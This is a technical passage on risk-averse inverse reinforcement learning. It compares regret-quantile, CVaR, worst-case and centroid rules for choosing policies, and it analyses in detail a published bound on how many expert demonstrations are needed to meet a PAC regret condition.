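The PAC condition limits the regret quantile, so the direct approach is to choose the policy with the smallest quantile. If any policy meets the PAC condition, this one does. In the example, every quantile of action 0's regret is 50, while action 1's is 150 for any $\delta$ below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so a learner with $\delta = 0.05$ picks action 0.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that optimising a quantile is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. The difficulty comes from choosing which posterior samples to ignore. If the posterior is represented by 1,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner may ignore the regret under 50 of them. Minimising the largest remaining regret is easy once those 50 are fixed, but there are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose them.

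Brown and Niekum had earlier tried a local search. They tested it on a grid of white and red cells with an exit in the centre. The learner sees one demonstration from one starting cell but must also act from a second. The demonstration shows that red is worse than white but not by how much. The search starts from the policy for the maximum-likelihood reward, under which red is only slightly worse, so this policy will cross red cells. Each step tests changes to the action in each state separately and keeps the one that most reduces the 99% regret quantile. The search stops when no single change lowers the quantile. The final policy avoids the red cells.

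This is a demonstration on one small problem, and the search can get stuck where an improvement needs two changes at once. The search also takes a lot of computation. On a grid with 81 states and four actions, each step has $81 \times 3 = 243$ candidate changes, and evaluating each under 2,000 posterior samples takes 486,000 policy evaluations per step.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk is the average regret in the worst $\delta$ share of the posterior. Unlike the quantile, it depends on how bad the tail is, and it is much easier to optimise. One can write it as

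$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(\pi) = \min_\sigma \left\{ \sigma + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,R_r(\pi) - \sigma) \mid D\right] \right\}.$$

Under the earlier posterior for the shortcut, regret was 1.16, 7.46 or 25.46 in the three worst cases, with probabilities 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. For $\delta = 0.05$, the best $\sigma$ is the 95% quantile, 1.16, so the conditional value at risk is $1.16 + (0.02 \times 6.30 + 0.01 \times 24.30)/0.05 = 8.54$. Raising the largest penalty to 3,000 would leave the quantile unchanged but raise the conditional value at risk to 543.

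Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst cases, is never below the quantile, so a policy that keeps it at or below $\epsilon$ meets the PAC condition. The converse is false, so when a policy's rare failures are very large, the learner may reject it even though it meets the condition.

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method of Brown and colleagues, combines this measure with the mean. It maximises

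$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,r)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[\psi(\pi,r)],$$

where $\psi$ measures performance and the second term averages its worst values. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the mean rule, and $\lambda = 0$ considers only the tail. The optimisation is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves in polynomial time. Its main variables are the visit counts $d_\pi(s,a)$ from the linearity proof. The constraints make the visits to each state equal the visits that start there plus the discounted visits that arrive from elsewhere. Dividing each action's count by the state's total gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

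For $\psi$ they use either the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. Neither measures regret against the best policy, and this can change which action the learner picks. Suppose that actions A and B return −100 and −101 under one reward, and 0 and 40 under another, and that the two rewards are equally likely. A learner that maximises the worst return picks A, because its worst return is higher by 1, and accepts a possible regret of 40. B is clearly better by regret, since its regret is at most 1. Regret also fits into the linear programme, because $V^*_r$ is a constant for each sampled reward, though the learner has to plan once per sample to compute it.

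In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues model a factory whose machines age through four states. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing costs little on average but has a small chance of a very large cost, which grows with age. The policy from the mean rule never replaces parts. With $\lambda = 0$, which optimizes only for the worst 1% of cases, the policy sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ greatly improve returns in the worst cases for a small loss in average return.

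Their second experiment uses a grid with red and white cells, where the only demonstration stays on white. The mean rule cuts across red. With $\lambda = 0$, the version measured against the demonstrator avoids red, but the version measured by return still crosses one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the route around red is longer. BROIL outperformed maximum-entropy and worst-case methods here, but Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior itself, so their comparison shows that the optimisation works but not whether the posterior was right. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

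BROIL policies are often random, and this can lower these risk measures in a slightly misleading way because regret averages over the policy's own randomness. In the example without action 0, each remaining action has a 95% regret quantile of 150. Tossing a coin between them gives an expected loss of 75 under both rewards, so the quantile falls to 75. Each run still loses either nothing or 150, so the lower quantile is no reassurance to someone who cannot accept a single loss of 150.

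### The worst case over plausible rewards

The most cautious rule minimises the largest regret over a set of plausible rewards. In the example, this again selects action 0, with a largest regret of 50. If the set has posterior probability at least $1-\delta$ and the largest regret within it is at most $\epsilon$, the policy meets the PAC condition. When the expert is Boltzmann-rational, no demonstration rules out any reward, so the learner has to construct such a set.

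Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop this rule for learners that have no distribution over rewards, only a set of rewards compatible with the data. Whether the learner must output a policy, a prediction or a reward, it chooses the one whose largest loss over the set is smallest. They call this minimized worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. It is 50 in the three-action example, and a learner that needs a lower value must collect more data.

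The Rob-ReL algorithm predicts how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in return allowed by the rewards compatible with the feedback, then reports the midpoint, so its error is at most half the range. In one test, a simulated person values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has six pieces of feedback about her preferences. The compatible differences run from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL predicts 0.20 with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39. Using an arbitrary compatible reward could have produced an error of up to 1.64.

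Choosing a policy is harder than making this kind of prediction, because regret is a convex function of the reward and maximising a convex function over a continuous set is computationally hard in general. With a finite list of posterior samples, the problem becomes another linear programme, but the guarantee then covers only the sampled rewards.

When the output is a reward, the robust choice is the Chebyshev centre, the point whose greatest distance from any compatible reward is smallest. It need not be a compatible reward itself. For the two rewards in the example, $(0, 50, -100)$ and $(0, -100, 50)$, the centre is $(0, -25, -25)$, and planning with it gives action 0. With equal odds, this is also the posterior mean. If the odds shift to 80:20 in favour of the first reward, the mean moves to $(0, 20, -70)$ and planning with it gives action 1, but the Chebyshev centre does not change.

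### Reward centroids

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, averages over the compatible rewards instead of guarding against the worst one. The linearity argument applies again, so minimising average regret amounts to planning with the average reward, or centroid.

The answer depends on how one weights the rewards, and uniform weights can favor some policies over others. Suppose an agent can either end the episode or continue to a second state with two actions, and the rewards for all four actions are uniform between −1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, continuing is optimal with probability 0.62 before the learner has seen any data, because the agent can pick the better of the two later rewards. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by bounding the values and the gaps between Q-values instead of the rewards. This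 gives all deterministic policies equal weight when the expert is optimal.

With these weights the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, it is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for the other actions there. For a Boltzmann-rational expert with policy $\pi_E$, it is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \ln \frac{\pi_E(a|s)}{\max_{a'} \pi_E(a'|s)}.$$

If the expert goes down nine times as often as right, the centroid is 0 for down and $\ln(1/9) \approx -2.2$ for right. Under the Boltzmann formula, each value equals $-\beta$ times the action's immediate regret. Total regret is the sum of immediate regrets weighted by visits, so planning with the centroid in the original environment gives an optimal policy for the true reward, even though that reward is still unknown.

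The centroid needs no sampling, but it cannot provide a PAC guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli use their weights as a mathematical device and do not assume that the expert's reward follows them, so there is no reason to treat the share of compatible rewards with a regret above $\epsilon$ as the probability that the true regret exceeds $\epsilon$.

### Which rule for which tolerance

The rules differ most while the evidence is still thin. Suppose the learner in the three-action example can ask a Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 0.01$ which action to take. Each answer of "1" multiplies the odds that action 1 is good by $e^{0.01 \times 150} = 4.48$. After one, two and three such answers, the probability is 0.818, 0.953 and 0.989. The table gives the action that each rule selects, with $\delta = 0.05$ for the quantile and the tail average:

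| Rule | No answers | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most probably optimal action | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% regret quantile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst case over both rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 60, action 0 meets the PAC condition before the expert answers any questions. A learner that uses the mean rule stops meeting the condition after the first answer, because it switches to action 1, which lowers the expected regret from 50 to 27 but has an 18% chance of a regret of 150. It meets the condition again after the second answer.

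With a tolerance of 10, action 0 never meets the condition, and no policy does until the expert's second answer. By then the first four rules all select action 1. The tail average needs a third answer to select it, because after two answers a 4.7% chance of losing 150 still makes up nearly all of the worst 5%. The worst-case learner never meets the condition, since its regret stays at 50 however many times the expert answers. If the tolerance is 150 or more, every action meets the condition.

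If the only goal is to meet the PAC condition, the regret quantile is the right objective, and the other rules are ways to find candidate policies with less computation. The learner can compute the mean-reward policy and a few BROIL policies from the same posterior samples, improve them by local search, and keep the one with the lowest estimated regret quantile. This choice depends only on the data, so it does not invalidate the posterior probability. But the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, so the learner should check the chosen policy on fresh posterior samples before relying on it.

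## Forecasting the number of demonstrations from the number of states

In their 2025 work on guarantees, Bajgar and colleagues derive a formula for predicting how many demonstrations the learner will need. It covers active queries about single states, so each demonstration is one expert action. Its only inputs are the number of states $|S|$, the number of actions $|A|$, the expert's rationality coefficient $\beta$, the discount factor $\gamma$, the tolerance $\epsilon$ and the posterior failure probability $\delta$.

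The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about where its policy goes wrong. As long as the policy fails the PAC condition, some query will reduce that uncertainty by at least a fixed amount on average. Dividing the initial uncertainty by this fixed amount gives an upper bound on the number of queries.

The numbers below come from the largest gridworld in their experiments. It has 100 states and five actions (four moves and staying put), with $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

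### A state where the apprentice may be wrong

The first lemma is the inequality from the section on guarantees. If the regret is at least $\epsilon$, then some state has an immediate regret of at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$. On the grid, a regret of at least 0.1 means that some state has an immediate regret of at least 0.01.

The second lemma brings in the posterior. Suppose the apprentice policy $\pi$ fails the PAC condition, so that its regret exceeds $\epsilon$ with probability greater than $\delta$. Every reward that makes it fail has at least one state with an immediate regret of at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$. The guilty state can differ from reward to reward, but there are only $|S|$ states to share the blame, so at least one of them satisfies

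$$P\left(V^*_r(s) - Q^*_r(s,\pi(s)) \ge (1-\gamma)\epsilon \mid D\right) \ge \frac{\delta}{|S|}.$$

On the grid this probability is at least $0.1/100 = 0.001$. This bound can be almost exact. If the apprentice's errors in the 100 states were independent and equally likely, a 10% chance of at least one error would mean an error probability of 0.00105 in each state.

### How much one answer reveals

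The proof assumes that the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. In the suspect state, that action is therefore optimal with probability at least $1/|A|$, or 0.2 on the grid. With probability at least $\delta/|S| = 0.001$, it is worse than the best action by at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon = 0.01$. One of the other four actions is best in each of those cases, so some action $a'$ is best in at least a quarter of them. The probability that $a'$ beats the apprentice's action by at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ is therefore at least $\delta/(|S|(|A|-1))$, or 0.00025.

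A Boltzmann-rational expert behaves differently in the two cases. If the apprentice is right, the expert picks the apprentice's action at least as often as $a'$. If $a'$ is better by $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ or more, the expert picks $a'$ more often, by a factor of at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$. That factor is only $e^{0.04} = 1.04$ on the grid. The expert takes the best action with probability at least $1/|A|$, and $a'$ is best in at least a $1/(|A|-1)$ share of these cases, so

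$$P(a' \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\pi(s) \mid \text{wrong}) \ge \frac{1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}}{|A|(|A|-1)}.$$

The right-hand side is $0.0392/20 = 0.00196$ on the grid.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance between the expert's behaviour when the apprentice is right and when the apprentice is wrong is therefore at least half of 0.00196, or 0.00098.

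Expected information gain uses another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \sum p \ln(p/q)$. If $E$ records which case holds and $A$ is the expert's answer, the expected gain is

$$I(A;E) = \sum_e P(e)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(p(A|e)\,\|\,p(A)\right).$$

By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is always at least twice the square of the total variation distance. For example, the distributions $(0.73, 0.27)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ are 0.23 apart in total variation, so their divergence must be at least 0.107, and it is 0.111.

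Since the expert's behaviour in the "right" case and in the "wrong" case differs by at least 0.00098, at least one of the two must differ from the average behaviour $p(A)$. Pinsker's inequality then gives a combined divergence of at least $0.00098^2 = 9.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Each case has probability at least 0.00025, so the expected gain is at least $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$ nats. In general it is at least

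$$g = \frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}.$$

For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats.

### Dividing the uncertainty by the gain

Bajgar and colleagues track how the queries reduce the entropy of a three-valued variable, defined for each state, each action the apprentice might take there, and each alternative to that action. The variable records whether the alternative is no better, better by less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$, or better by at least that much. The middle value leaves a gap between the other two. Without it, the learner might have to distinguish a loss just below the threshold from one just above it, even though the expert acts almost identically in both cases.

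There are $|S||A|(|A|-1)$ such variables, or 2,000 on the grid. A three-valued variable has an entropy of at most $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats, so the total is at most 2,197 nats, whatever the prior. If $h$ is the entropy of these variables under the prior, the expected number of queries until the PAC condition holds is at most $h/g$. Substituting the maximum entropy gives the corollary:

$$B = \frac{4 \ln 3\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2}.$$

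For the grid, $B = 2197/(2.4 \times 10^{-10})$, or about $9 \times 10^{12}$ expert actions. At one per second, they would take 290,000 years.

In the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* version of the paper, Bajgar and colleagues use a slightly different proof and get a smaller numerator, $8 \ln 2\,|A|^4|S|^2$. That proof also requires distinguishing a best action from a slightly worse one, which takes three values per variable instead of two, so $\ln 2$ should probably be $\ln 3$. With that change, the bound for the grid is $3.6 \times 10^{11}$, still far too large to be practical.

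### Checking the proof

Bajgar and colleagues finish the proof by solving $0 \le H_0 - Ng$ for $N$, where $H_0$ is the initial entropy and $N$ is the number of queries. This would be enough if every answer lowered the entropy by at least $g$, but entropy falls only on average, and $N$ depends on the answers.

In the first gridworld, an expert's answer can increase the learner's uncertainty. Suppose the learner assigns the hazard a probability of 0.02, which gives an entropy of 0.098 nats. If the expert then goes down from the start, the probability rises to 0.10 and the entropy to 0.33 nats. If the expert goes right, the entropy drops almost to zero. The expected entropy after the query is 0.064 nats, less than the initial 0.098, so the query is still informative on average.

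The missing step is a short optional-stopping argument. Let $H_t$ be the entropy after $t$ queries and $T$ the first time the PAC condition holds. Until $T$, the quantity $H_t + gt$ never rises on average, so for any fixed $n$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[H_{\min(T,n)}\right] + g\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min(T,n)\right] \le H_0.$$

Entropy is never negative, so $\mathbb{E}[\min(T,n)] \le H_0/g$ for every $n$, and letting $n$ grow gives $\mathbb{E}[T] \le H_0/g$, which proves the theorem. Probability theorists call this result the additive drift theorem, and Kötzing and Krejca (2018) prove it for any non-negative process in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*. Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, illustrates it with a lottery winner whose million dollars shrinks by an average of 10,000 dollars a day. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gambles and gains on some days.

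The proof also establishes a slightly stronger result than the theorem states. The theorem assumes that no policy meets the PAC condition, but the proof uses only the failure of the policy that takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state. The bound therefore limits the time until that policy meets the condition. A learner that also checks other policies may finish sooner, as the three-action example showed for a tolerance of 60.

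Whatever the learner's prior, the corollary bounds the expected number of queries averaged over rewards drawn from that prior. The bound may not hold for a particular expert. If the expert's true reward had a prior probability of 0.02, the expected number of queries under that reward could be up to 50 times the bound.

### How the bound depends on each quantity

The table changes one number at a time in the grid example.

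| Change | Bound multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 200 states instead of 100 | 4 |
| $\delta = 0.05$ instead of 0.1 | 2 |
| $\epsilon = 0.05$ instead of 0.1 | 3.9 |
| $\beta = 2$ instead of 4 | 3.9 |
| $\gamma = 0.95$ instead of 0.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 actions instead of 5 | 205 |

One of the two factors of $|S|$ comes from the second lemma, because the failure probability may be spread so evenly that even the state with the largest share has only $\delta/|S|$ of it. The other comes from the initial entropy, because each state adds variables that the learner may have to infer. A prior that links the states, for instance by giving all lava squares the same reward, shrinks the entropy factor.

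Bajgar and colleagues describe the result as having an "inverse dependence" on both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. For $\delta$ this is right. For $\epsilon$ the formula is steeper, since $1-e^{-x}$ is close to $x$ when $x$ is small, and the bound then grows as

$$\frac{1}{\beta^2(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}.$$

Halving a small tolerance roughly quadruples the bound. The bound depends on $\beta$ and $\epsilon$ only through their product, so changing the units of reward does not affect it.

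When $\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ is large, the squared term approaches 1, so the bound barely changes with the tolerance or the expert's reliability. For a nearly perfect expert on the grid, the bound levels off at $1.4 \times 10^{10}$. With a perfect expert, the learner would need at most 100 queries, because seeing the optimal action once in each state is enough to copy the expert.

The number of actions has the steepest effect on the forecast, which includes a factor of $|A|^7$. Two of the seven powers come from counting pairs of actions in the entropy, one from the share of the failures due to the alternative $a'$, and four from squaring $|A|(|A|-1)$ in Pinsker's inequality.

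### One state and two actions

We can see how far the bound overshoots in a problem small enough to solve exactly. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and the episode ends after one step. One action is better than the other by a known gap, and each is equally likely a priori to be the better one. The gap times $\beta$ is 1, the tolerance is just below the gap, and $\delta = 0.05$.

The expert picks the better action with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.731$, so each answer moves the log-odds between the two hypotheses up or down by 1. The learner can stop when the odds reach 19 to 1, which is a log-odds of $\ln 19 = 2.94$, so it stops once one action leads by three answers. The posterior failure probability is then $1/(1+e^3) = 0.047$.

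The lead moves towards the better action by $0.731 - 0.269 = 0.462$ per query on average. It ends at 3 in favour of the better action with probability 0.953 and at 3 in favour of the worse one with probability 0.047, so the average final lead is 2.72 in favour of the better action. The expected number of queries is therefore $2.72/0.462 = 5.9$.

The theorem gives a minimum gain of $g = 0.05 \times 0.632^2/16 = 0.00125$ nats. The bound is $0.693/0.00125 = 555$ queries with the true prior entropy of $\ln 2$, and 1,760 queries with the maximum entropy of $2\ln 3$. The bound of 1,760 is needlessly high even for a learner that knows nothing about the gap, because it treats the two variables as independent, even though two actions cannot both be better than each other.

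Nearly all of the excess in the figure of 555 comes from the gain per query. The learner stops with 0.19 nats of uncertainty left, so it has to remove only 0.50 of its 0.69 nats, and it removes them at an average rate of 0.085 nats per query, 68 times the guaranteed rate. Its first query yields 0.111 nats, 89 times the guarantee. One can trace that factor through the proof:

- The apprentice is wrong with probability 0.5 at this point, but the proof counts only $\delta = 0.05$. This loses a factor of 10.
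- The expert's behaviour in the two cases differs by 0.462 in total variation, but the proof credits only 0.158. It leaves out the expert's preference for the apprentice's action when the apprentice is right, and it assumes that the expert picks the better action half the time instead of 73% of the time. After squaring, this loses a factor of 8.5.
- Pinsker's inequality itself loses only 4%.

The first of these losses grows as $\delta$ shrinks:

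| $\delta$ | Lead needed | Average number of queries | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 5.9 | 555 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 12.9 | 5,550 |
| 0.0005 | 8 | 17.3 | 55,500 |

Cutting $\delta$ by a factor of 100 triples the required number of answers but multiplies the bound by 100. The required number grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, not $1/\delta$, because each further answer in favour of one action multiplies the odds by a constant. This logarithmic growth holds well beyond the toy problem. *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012) proves that the lowest possible cost of identifying a hypothesis, when one chooses which observations to make, grows logarithmically in the reciprocal of the error probability.

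The bound's dependence on the tolerance better reflects how many queries the learner needs. If the gap and the tolerance are ten times smaller, so that the gap times $\beta$ is 0.1, the learner needs a lead of 30 answers, and the lead grows by only 0.05 per query. The learner then needs 544 queries on average, 92 times as many as before, while the bound rises by a factor of 44, to about 24,500. So the number of queries needed does grow roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ when the actions differ by barely more than the tolerance. When one action is much better than the rest, a few of the expert's answers are enough to show it, but the bound still allows for the smallest gap that matters.

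### A budget that is enough with high probability

Someone who has to book an expert's time in advance needs more than a bound on the average number of queries. Markov's inequality turns the bound $B$ into a budget of $B/\kappa$ queries, which falls short with probability at most $\kappa$. In the two-action problem with $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$, the bound of 555 gives a budget of 11,100 queries, but under the exact distribution 13 queries are enough in 96% of runs.

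A different conversion needs fewer queries when $\kappa$ is small. The corollary holds for every prior, so it still applies when the learner's current posterior is treated as the prior for the remaining queries. Whatever the answers so far, the next $2B$ queries will therefore be enough to meet the PAC condition with probability at least one half. The chance that $m$ such blocks all fail is at most $2^{-m}$. With $B = 1{,}760$, ten blocks make 35,200 queries, after which the probability that the learner has not met the PAC condition is below 0.001. Markov's inequality alone would require 1.76 million queries for the same guarantee.

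### More states

Suppose there are 100 copies of the two-action problem, and the apprentice must be right in all of them with posterior probability 0.95. The learner can query each state until one action leads by eight. This leaves a failure probability of 0.00034 per state, or at most 0.034 overall, and takes $100 \times 17.3 = 1{,}730$ queries on average. The theorem's argument, applied to this stricter condition with the true prior entropy of $100\ln 2$, gives $555 \times 100^2$, or 5.6 million queries.

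Increasing the number of states from one to 100 multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 290, while the bound grows by a factor of 10,000. The growth is roughly $|S|\ln|S|$. The factor of $|S|$ arises because each state needs its own demonstrations, and the logarithm arises because each state must reach a smaller failure probability as the number of states grows.

The bound is quadratic because it treats every query as only as informative as the least informative ones, made when the learner has almost finished and little doubt remains in each state. Early queries are far more informative. Kötzing shows the same effect in the coupon collector's problem, where a collector receives one random coupon a day and wants all $n$ kinds. When only one kind is missing, the chance of receiving it is $1/n$ a day. Using that rate throughout gives a bound of $n^2$ days, while allowing for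 the faster progress at the start gives $n(1+\ln n)$. For 100 kinds, the bounds are 10,000 and 561 days. A proof that tracked the failure probability as it fell might improve the bound for inverse reinforcement learning in a similar way, but Bajgar and colleagues do not attempt one and say that they do not claim the bound is tight.

An older result does have the logarithm. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an expert who usually takes the optimal action but errs at a limited rate. The learner has a finite list $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate policies and asks about states where the candidates disagree. Its chance of settling on the wrong candidate is at most $\delta$ after

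$$t \ge \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

queries, where $\lambda$ depends on the noise and on how well a single state can split the list. With 1,000 candidates and $\lambda = 0.01$, this gives 990 queries for $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,451 for $\delta = 0.0005$. Here $\delta$ is a fixed-truth probability over the expert's noise and the learner's own random choices, so it is not the posterior probability of the PAC condition.

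Bajgar and colleagues write that no earlier active method for noisy experts came with theoretical guarantees, but this overlooks the theorem of Melo and Lopes. Unlike that theorem, their own guarantee is about regret, uses the Boltzmann model, and doesn't restrict how the candidate rewards relate to one another. Melo and Lopes require that a series of steps connect any two states, with the recommended action changing for at most one candidate reward at each step.

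That condition fails if every state's reward is free to vary. Melo and Lopes point out that any assignment of actions to states is then optimal for some reward. An answer in one state therefore implies nothing about the others, so the learner has to sample them all, and active querying offers little advantage. The number of demonstrations needed then grows at least linearly with the number of states, and only a prior or a restricted family of rewards can remove that dependence.

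### The grid in practice

On the 10×10 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that the learner had reached the PAC condition with $\epsilon = \delta = 0.1$ by its 50th query, on average over 16 random grids. The bound is about 180 billion times larger than this number of queries. However, the theorem does not cover the learner's query rule, a variant that weights each state by how often the apprentice is expected to visit it.

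The learner made fifty queries, so it checked at most half of the 100 states. It didn't need to check them all, because episodes began in only two states and the apprentice never visits much of the grid. The theorem doesn't take this into account, and allows for the apprentice's serious error being in any state and the learner having to find out about all 2,000 pairs of actions.

The entropy figure of 2,197 nats alone accounts for a factor of at least 27. An answer with five possible values carries at most $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats, so the learner met the condition after 50 answers had resolved at most about 80 of those nats. The rest of the difference comes from the gain per query, for which the proof uses $2.4 \times 10^{-10}$ nats.

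### Refinements

Bajgar and colleagues suggest several ways to tighten the result. One, for large environments, is to replace $|S|$ in the second lemma with the number of states within $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps of a starting state, which is ten steps when $\gamma = 0.9$. In an open 10×10 grid, 64 states lie within ten moves of a corner and all 100 lie within ten moves of a central square, so the reduction is small. It could be much larger in an environment with a million states.

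This refinement needs care because discounting reduces the weight of later steps only gradually. Steps after the tenth still carry $0.9^{10} = 35\%$ of the total weight. If the apprentice could lose 10 at each step, the later steps would contribute less than 0.05 to the regret only after 73 steps. A rigorous version would either count states over that longer stretch or reserve part of the tolerance for errors at later steps. States that the apprentice cannot reach can be left out without any such allowance.

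Short episodes also reduce the total discounted weight. If the apprentice always finishes within $L$ steps, this weight is $(1-\gamma^L)/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $L = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 3.44 instead of 10, so a regret of 0.1 implies an immediate regret of at least 0.029 in some state, instead of 0.01. The expert reveals the larger loss more readily, which lowers the bound on the grid by a factor of 7.8.

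The bound's dependence on the number of actions is also looser than necessary. The entropy budget covers every policy the apprentice might adopt, but in practice the learner soon settles on one action in most states and only refines its estimate of how good that action is. In the journal version, Bajgar and colleagues expect that following a single policy would remove one factor of $|A|$. They also say the proof can be adapted to other apprentice policies, such as the one with the lowest expected regret, if the policy's action in each state is nearly optimal with probability above $1/|A|$. The safe action in the three-action example fails this condition because it is certain to lose 50.

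The same bound holds for the number of whole trajectories, instead of single actions, if the learner can choose where each trajectory starts, because a trajectory includes the expert's action in its first state. A trajectory usually reveals more than its first action does, but Bajgar and colleagues could not lower the bound without further assumptions, because an episode might end after one step. If the learner picks states at random instead, it finds the informative one on average once in $|S|$ tries, and the same proof gives a bound proportional to $|S|^3$.

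Simulation is a better way to set a budget than the formula. One can draw a reward from the prior, simulate a Boltzmann-rational expert's answers under that reward, and count the queries until the PAC condition holds. Repeating this gives the whole distribution of the count, and so a budget for any $\kappa$, without Markov's inequality. Bajgar and colleagues report about five minutes of computing per query on the 10×10 grid, so a simulated run of 50 queries would take around four hours on a single processor thread, though runs can go in parallel. The forecast will be unreliable if the prior is poor.

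## How the prior over rewards changes the number

The bound of nine trillion queries for the 10×10 grid covers the most uncertain prior possible. Most learners start with more information, for instance that every lava square carries the same penalty. This information can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but if it is wrong, the learner may stop before requesting any.

### Fewer candidate rewards

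Suppose the grid has three kinds of difficult terrain, and the penalty for each kind takes one of ten values, which gives $K = 10^3 = 1{,}000$ candidate rewards. A reward determines every Q-value, so it determines all 2,000 of the three-valued variables whose entropy appears in the information-gain theorem. Their joint entropy therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the reward, which is at most $\ln K = 6.9$ nats. Without the restriction to 1,000 rewards, the maximum was 2,197 nats.

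Dividing by the same minimum gain per query gives a bound of

$$\frac{4 \ln K\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)^2},$$

or $2.9 \times 10^{10}$ queries, 318 times fewer than before. This is still useless as a budget, but it grows in proportion to $|S|$ instead of $|S|^2$.

If there are fewer candidate rewards than states, the remaining factor of $|S|$ can also be removed. It came from dividing the failure probability among the states, but we can divide it among the $K$ rewards instead. If the policy fails with probability above $\delta$, some reward accounts for at least $\delta/K$ of that probability, and under this reward the apprentice errs badly in some state. Bajgar and colleagues do not take this step, but the rest of their proof holds unchanged. With ten candidates, the bound is then about a billion queries for a grid of either a hundred or a million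 squares.

Entropy is also low when the prior strongly favours one candidate. If one of the 1,000 rewards has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.13 nats and the bound falls by a further factor of 55. But the theorem bounds only an average over the prior, so it gives only a weak guarantee on how long the learner needs when one of the other 999 rewards is true.

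### The prior probability of the true reward

To cover that case, fix the true reward $r^*$ and take one wrong candidate $r$. After $n$ answers, the ratio of their posterior probabilities is

$$x_n = \frac{p(r)}{p(r^*)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(a_i|s_i,r)}{P(a_i|s_i,r^*)}.$$

The posterior probability of $r$ is at most $x_n$ and at most 1, so it is also at most $\sqrt{x_n}$. The square root makes the average easy to calculate. When the expert answers according to $r^*$, each query multiplies the expected value of $\sqrt{x_n}$ by

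$$\rho = \sum_a P(a|s,r^*)\sqrt{\frac{P(a|s,r)}{P(a|s,r^*)}} = \sum_a \sqrt{P(a|s,r)\,P(a|s,r^*)}.$$

This number is the overlap of the two action distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. If every query has the same overlap,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(r|D)\right] \le \sqrt{\frac{p(r)}{p(r^*)}}\;\rho^n.$$

By Markov's inequality, the posterior probability of $r$ is at most $\delta$, except with probability $\kappa$ over the expert's answers, once

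$$n \ge \frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta\kappa} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p(r)}{p(r^*)}}{\ln(1/\rho)}.$$

In the earlier problem with one state and two actions, $\beta$ times the gap was 1, so the expert chose the better action with probability 0.731. The wrong reward swaps the two probabilities, so $\rho = 2\sqrt{0.731 \times 0.269} = 0.887$. With an even prior and $\delta = \kappa = 0.05$, the formula gives $5.99/0.120$, or 50 queries.

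A sharper argument applies a tail bound to the likelihood ratio itself. Birgé (2014), in *About the non-asymptotic behaviour of Bayes estimators*, shows that the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a wrong hypothesis reaches $y$ with probability at most $e^{-y/2}\rho^n$. The wrong reward keeps a posterior probability of 0.05 or more only if the ratio is at least 1/19, so the requirement is $\sqrt{19}\,\rho^n \le 0.05$, which 38 queries satisfy. Since this problem is small enough to solve exactly, we can compare all the answers:

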